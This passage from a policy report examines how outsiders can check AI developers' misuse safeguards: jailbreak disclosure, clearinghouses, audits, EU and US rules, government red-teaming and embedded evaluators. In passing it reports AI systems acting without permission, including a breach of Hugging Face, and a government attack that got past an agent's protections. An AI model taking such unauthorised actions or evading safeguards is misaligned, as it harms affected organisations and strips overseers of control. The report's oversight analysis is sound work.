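- Regularly share jailbreaks and fixes with other developers. The Frontier Model Forum already has an agreement for this among its members, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to publish how much they use it.

The second change would address the main weakness of a developer grading its own flaws. The developer could still reject an outside expert's view, but if its published statistics showed that it usually did, readers would have good reason to distrust its grades.

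In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to take over much of this work. It would check who is submitting a report and grade the jailbreak with help from outside specialists. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and keep the details secret long enough for developers to fix the problem. After that, the researcher could publish and receive a bounty funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks people had found in each model, how severe they were, and how long the fixes took.

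Their model is CERT/CC, which already does this for software flaws. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. This lets researchers start without first creating a new institution. But the project is still early, and developers don't have to respond to the reports. CERT/CC would presumably also need biologists, and secure ways to handle their assessments, before it could grade a jailbreak that produced instructions for a weapon.

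A clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models, so one break-in could expose all of them. It would also have to decide whether to send a working prompt to a developer with poor security, and how to handle open-weight models. It could reduce these risks by storing the most harmful answers separately and sending each developer only what it needs to reproduce the problem.

Developers differ in how much of this they accept. Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong approach to jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term research. That is a reason to allow more time for fixes, but a company can't start fixing a flaw it doesn't know about. Anthropic's cyber programme already meets most of the demands on confidentiality, though it pays researchers nothing. In its redeployment post, Anthropic also promised to tell the government quickly about significant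 jailbreaks and to share the resulting safeguards for independent testing.

The Fable case shows why it matters who is notified first. Amazon's report reached the White House before the government and Anthropic had agreed on what it showed, and in mid-June it was still unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic, according to Kahn. A clearinghouse would have sent the government and Anthropic the same report, with an independent grade and a period for repairs. The Commerce Department could still have acted at once, because an agreement between researchers and companies doesn't bind the government.

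Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in June that AI companies might become less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with the government after seeing what had happened to Anthropic (Ma (2026), in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner wanted Congress to set rules for testing and approving the most advanced models. Reporting a jailbreak would be less risky for a company if those rules stated how severe a jailbreak had to be before the government could restrict a model, and how long the developer had to fix it first.

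## Who can check what is not published?

A developer that keeps its threat models and working jailbreaks secret can still show them to an outsider, who keeps the details confidential and publishes a verdict. Readers then have to trust the outsider, so they need to know what the outsider saw, who paid for the work, and whether the developer could change the verdict. European law now gives a regulator access to some of this evidence. In the United States, most access depends on voluntary agreements with developers.

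### Reading the evidence and repeating the test

According to the Frontier Model Forum, third-party assessments can confirm a developer's claims, add an independent method, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. A reviewer may be able to confirm a claim just by reading the developer's files, but has to attack the safeguards to test them independently.

Suppose a developer received 400 reports from a bug bounty and says that none contained a universal jailbreak. A reviewer with access to the files can check whether the developer set its definition of one beforehand, recount the hours, and regrade some of the reports. If the reviewer regrades 60 randomly chosen reports and agrees with every grade, up to about 18 of the 400 grades could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. Regrading the 60 highest-scoring reports would probably be more useful, since a missed universal jailbreak is most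 likely to be among them. Neither method can find a jailbreak that the testers never tried.

Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, a private version of its August risk report and other internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

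METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had been harsher in May, writing that the same section of an earlier risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Both reviews were about AI speeding up AI research, so they aren't evidence about misuse filters, but they show that a reviewer with confidential access can publicly disagree with the company.

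Readers still can't check METR's reasoning for themselves. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the company had cut a good deal from a METR report published that November and that the cuts would make it harder for outsiders to verify, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

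### What developers must tell the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing, including red-teaming. This category covers the most capable models.

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. In its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often need to adopt at least the state of the art, and that they must keep assessing whether their mitigations work. The chapter also calls for safeguards that resist jailbreaking and lists input and output filters as examples, so it covers misuse safeguards. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies that don't follow the Code must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

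For each model, signatories send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI. The report must cover evaluation results, the safeguards and their limitations, and any available reports from outside evaluators. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

Five samples reveal very little about a red-team test. If 1% of all attempts got past the safeguards, five random attempts would have only a 5% chance of including one that did. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing a successful attempt.

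The public gets much less information than the AI Office does. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report "as necessary", in LexBlog's words, and can remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. The summary only has to describe the results at a high level, so a company could probably leave out how many hours the testers worked, how it defines a universal jailbreak and how many were found.

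The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model, order a recall, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Access is probably the most useful of these powers for checking safeguards, because experts working for the Commission could attack the safeguards instead of relying on the developer's account.

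### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that make the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. When they release a new model, they must publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological weapon. These developers must also publish a framework that explains how they decide whether their mitigations are good enough.

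The law therefore implies safeguard red-teaming but doesn't name it. A company could perhaps comply by writing that it had tested its filters and found them adequate.

Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. No official automatically receives that version, though the attorney general could presumably obtain it in an investigation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that claimed to have found no universal jailbreak after redacting one from its documents would be taking a legal risk.

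A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over documents. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after the company's AI systems repeatedly acted without permission, including in a breach of the AI company Hugging Face. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, said 80 incidents showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The complaint is about what OpenAI's systems did on their own, so the case may reveal little about the company's filters against misuse by customers.

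New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law and covers testing in similarly general terms. It gives developers 72 hours to report serious safety incidents to the state.

Audits could reveal more than the reports published in either state. California passed auditing laws in September 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly independent audits from 2028. An auditor could read what a developer has redacted and compare it with the public version. But if the auditor checks only whether a company followed its own policy, a company that follows a weak policy will pass. A yearly audit may also come too late for someone deciding whether to use a model, since developers replace them every few months.

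Virginia is considering a voluntary system. In 2026 it told a state commission to study whether expert bodies could check AI systems against safety benchmarks and give those that pass a seal of approval, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*. A seal would be easy for customers to understand, but it would need an expiry date because developers change their filters often.

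### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI, its US counterpart, test models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company as one of the first to sign such agreements.

The UK institute began red-teaming OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, first on ChatGPT Agent and later on GPT-5 as well. It worked with the company every week and had tools that the public doesn't, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (brainai-pro.pages.dev, 2025), which summarizes OpenAI's account. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and built an attack that got past its protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day.

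This is a much more demanding check than reading a report, because the testers attack the safeguards directly and can try again after a repair. Taxpayers fund the testers, who therefore don't rely on the developer for their next contract but still need it to give them access and time. For example, the institute had only a brief initial window to test Claude Fable 5.

The public also often learns what government testers found from the company whose model they tested. OpenAI published the UK institute's unflattering results on GPT-5.6, and Anthropic published CAISI's favourable opinion of Fable's safeguards. Each company chose which details to include.

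Governments could publish more without helping attackers. UK AISI summarises a Canadian government institute's case for "maximum transparency", in which evaluators state clearly what they tested and how, but withhold hazardous datasets and details of jailbreaks. If official testers published short statements of how many hours they spent testing, how they defined success and how many jailbreaks they found, readers wouldn't have to rely on a company's summary.

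### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Later that month, both companies signed a White House accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who would assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and a company could keep this pledge without letting anyone attack its misuse filters.

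By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced these arrangements:

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main terms | Does it cover misuse safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions | Possibly |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Limited access. Anthropic must approve publication | Probably, in part |
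| Faculty, part of Accenture, at Anthropic | Models, alignment and safeguards | Still being settled when announced | Yes |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months. Two public reports | No |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Access to that run only, in the first phase | No |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks on site | No |
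| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers | No |

OpenAI says the initial assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use", where alignment means whether a model does what its developer intends. None of the four projects is about customers who try to get help with weapons. All four assessors could do their jobs well without anyone testing whether the biology filters on OpenAI's public products work.

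Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists red-teaming and safeguard testing among Faculty's tasks. SecureBio's review concerns biological weapons, but SecureBio is in the lowest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in this tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. METR, in the top tier, has similar publication rights and the most access, but it cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture.

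The evaluator with the most relevant expertise in biological misuse therefore has the weakest right to publish. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and rights after the current review. Anthropic has some reason to start cautiously with hazardous biology, but SecureBio already decides what is too dangerous to print in its own reports. Anthropic could also have asked for the right to redact instead of the right to approve.

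OpenAI's assessors face other limits. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Transluce can't tell the public about results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

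Critics say this is far from what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessment teams and chooses which staff the teams can interview. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements describe many of the same restrictions. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

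Employees may also be reluctant to talk. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not OpenAI was justified, other employees now have a reason to tell an assessor as little as possible. Yet an employee might be the only person who could tell an assessor that a misuse filter was switched off in one product, as one was for Anthropic's contractor chats.

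### SecureBio and the AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have started to write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has a standard called AEF-1 that covers access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, the description of methods and results, and the handling of sensitive information. SecureBio helped write the standard and has published how it applies each part.

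SecureBio tests a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will use, with its safeguards on. It also asks for a version with the safeguards off, and it publishes which versions it received. If it thinks its access was too limited to judge something, it says so.

SecureBio asks companies to cover its costs for some work and accepts no funding for other work. It discloses which applies and says payment never depends on the results. Developers see each report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove a result for making the model look bad. If SecureBio redacts anything, it says whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

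SecureBio also tries to stop developers from training their models to pass its tests. It keeps some tasks private and compares models' performance on these with their performance on the tasks it shares. A model that did much better on the shared tasks may have been trained to pass them. Developers get summary statistics, so they can't see exactly which tasks their model failed.

SecureBio publishes its own reports or statements alongside a company's, as it did for GPT-5.5, so that the company can't quote its findings out of context. This is its most useful practice for outside readers, because its own report can give the configuration tested, the access SecureBio had and the results, even if the company's system card says only that SecureBio tested the model.

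However, evaluators apply the standard to themselves, and those with little money may accept worse terms than it recommends because they would otherwise get no access. SecureBio's work at Anthropic is already a test of the standard's principles. SecureBio says it controls the analysis and write-up of its public reports, but Anthropic can withhold approval for the current report. Anthropic may never use that power, but readers can't easily tell a blocked report from an unfinished one.

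Developers could also interpret "confidential business information" broadly. A developer might argue that its classifier's weak points are trade secrets, even though a safeguard review is supposed to assess them. SecureBio would then have to explain, without revealing the details, that it had found something serious.

### Money, time and the right to publish

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Yet it pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic, but an embarrassing finding could still damage a valuable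 partnership. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

Tech Policy Press published a proposal for AI companies to pay into a common fund for independent assessments, in which the Frontier Model Forum would bring together the first members. The fund would make it harder for one company to punish an evaluator by cancelling a contract. But the Forum is an industry body, so the companies being assessed would need to give up control over who gets the money.

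Evaluators also have far less time than the developers they check. METR's investigators spent a total of six days on site at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. They had so much material to review that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". A team of three that spent six eight-hour days attacking a filter would put in 144 hours. If they found no universal jailbreak, that would support only the claim that finding one takes at least 48 hours on average.

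Companies have also tried to control what evaluators publish. As late as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

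Giving reviewers the right to disclose that evidence was redacted helps with this problem. Suppose a reviewer writes that a developer's biology safeguards are adequate, but that this conclusion depends on redacted evidence. Readers can't check that evidence, but they know how much they are taking on trust. If the reviewer couldn't mention the redaction, readers might trust the conclusion too much.

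Confidential review works best for material that nobody should publish, such as threat models and harmful test questions. A biologist who has seen them can tell the public whether the questions covered the difficult steps. Confidential review is a poor substitute for publishing figures that are safe to release, such as the hours spent on testing or the share of legitimate requests blocked. A hospital might accept a filter that blocks one virology question in ten, but a virology laboratory couldn't work with it, so a reviewer's verdict that the rate is "reasonable" doesn't help either of them decide.

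SecureBio points out that nobody requires developers to act on what outside evaluators find. It wants the US government to require independent biological evaluations of any model the government buys or uses, and to offer legal protection to developers who submit to testing and address the risks found. A developer that ignored a serious finding would then lose that protection and perhaps a government contract.
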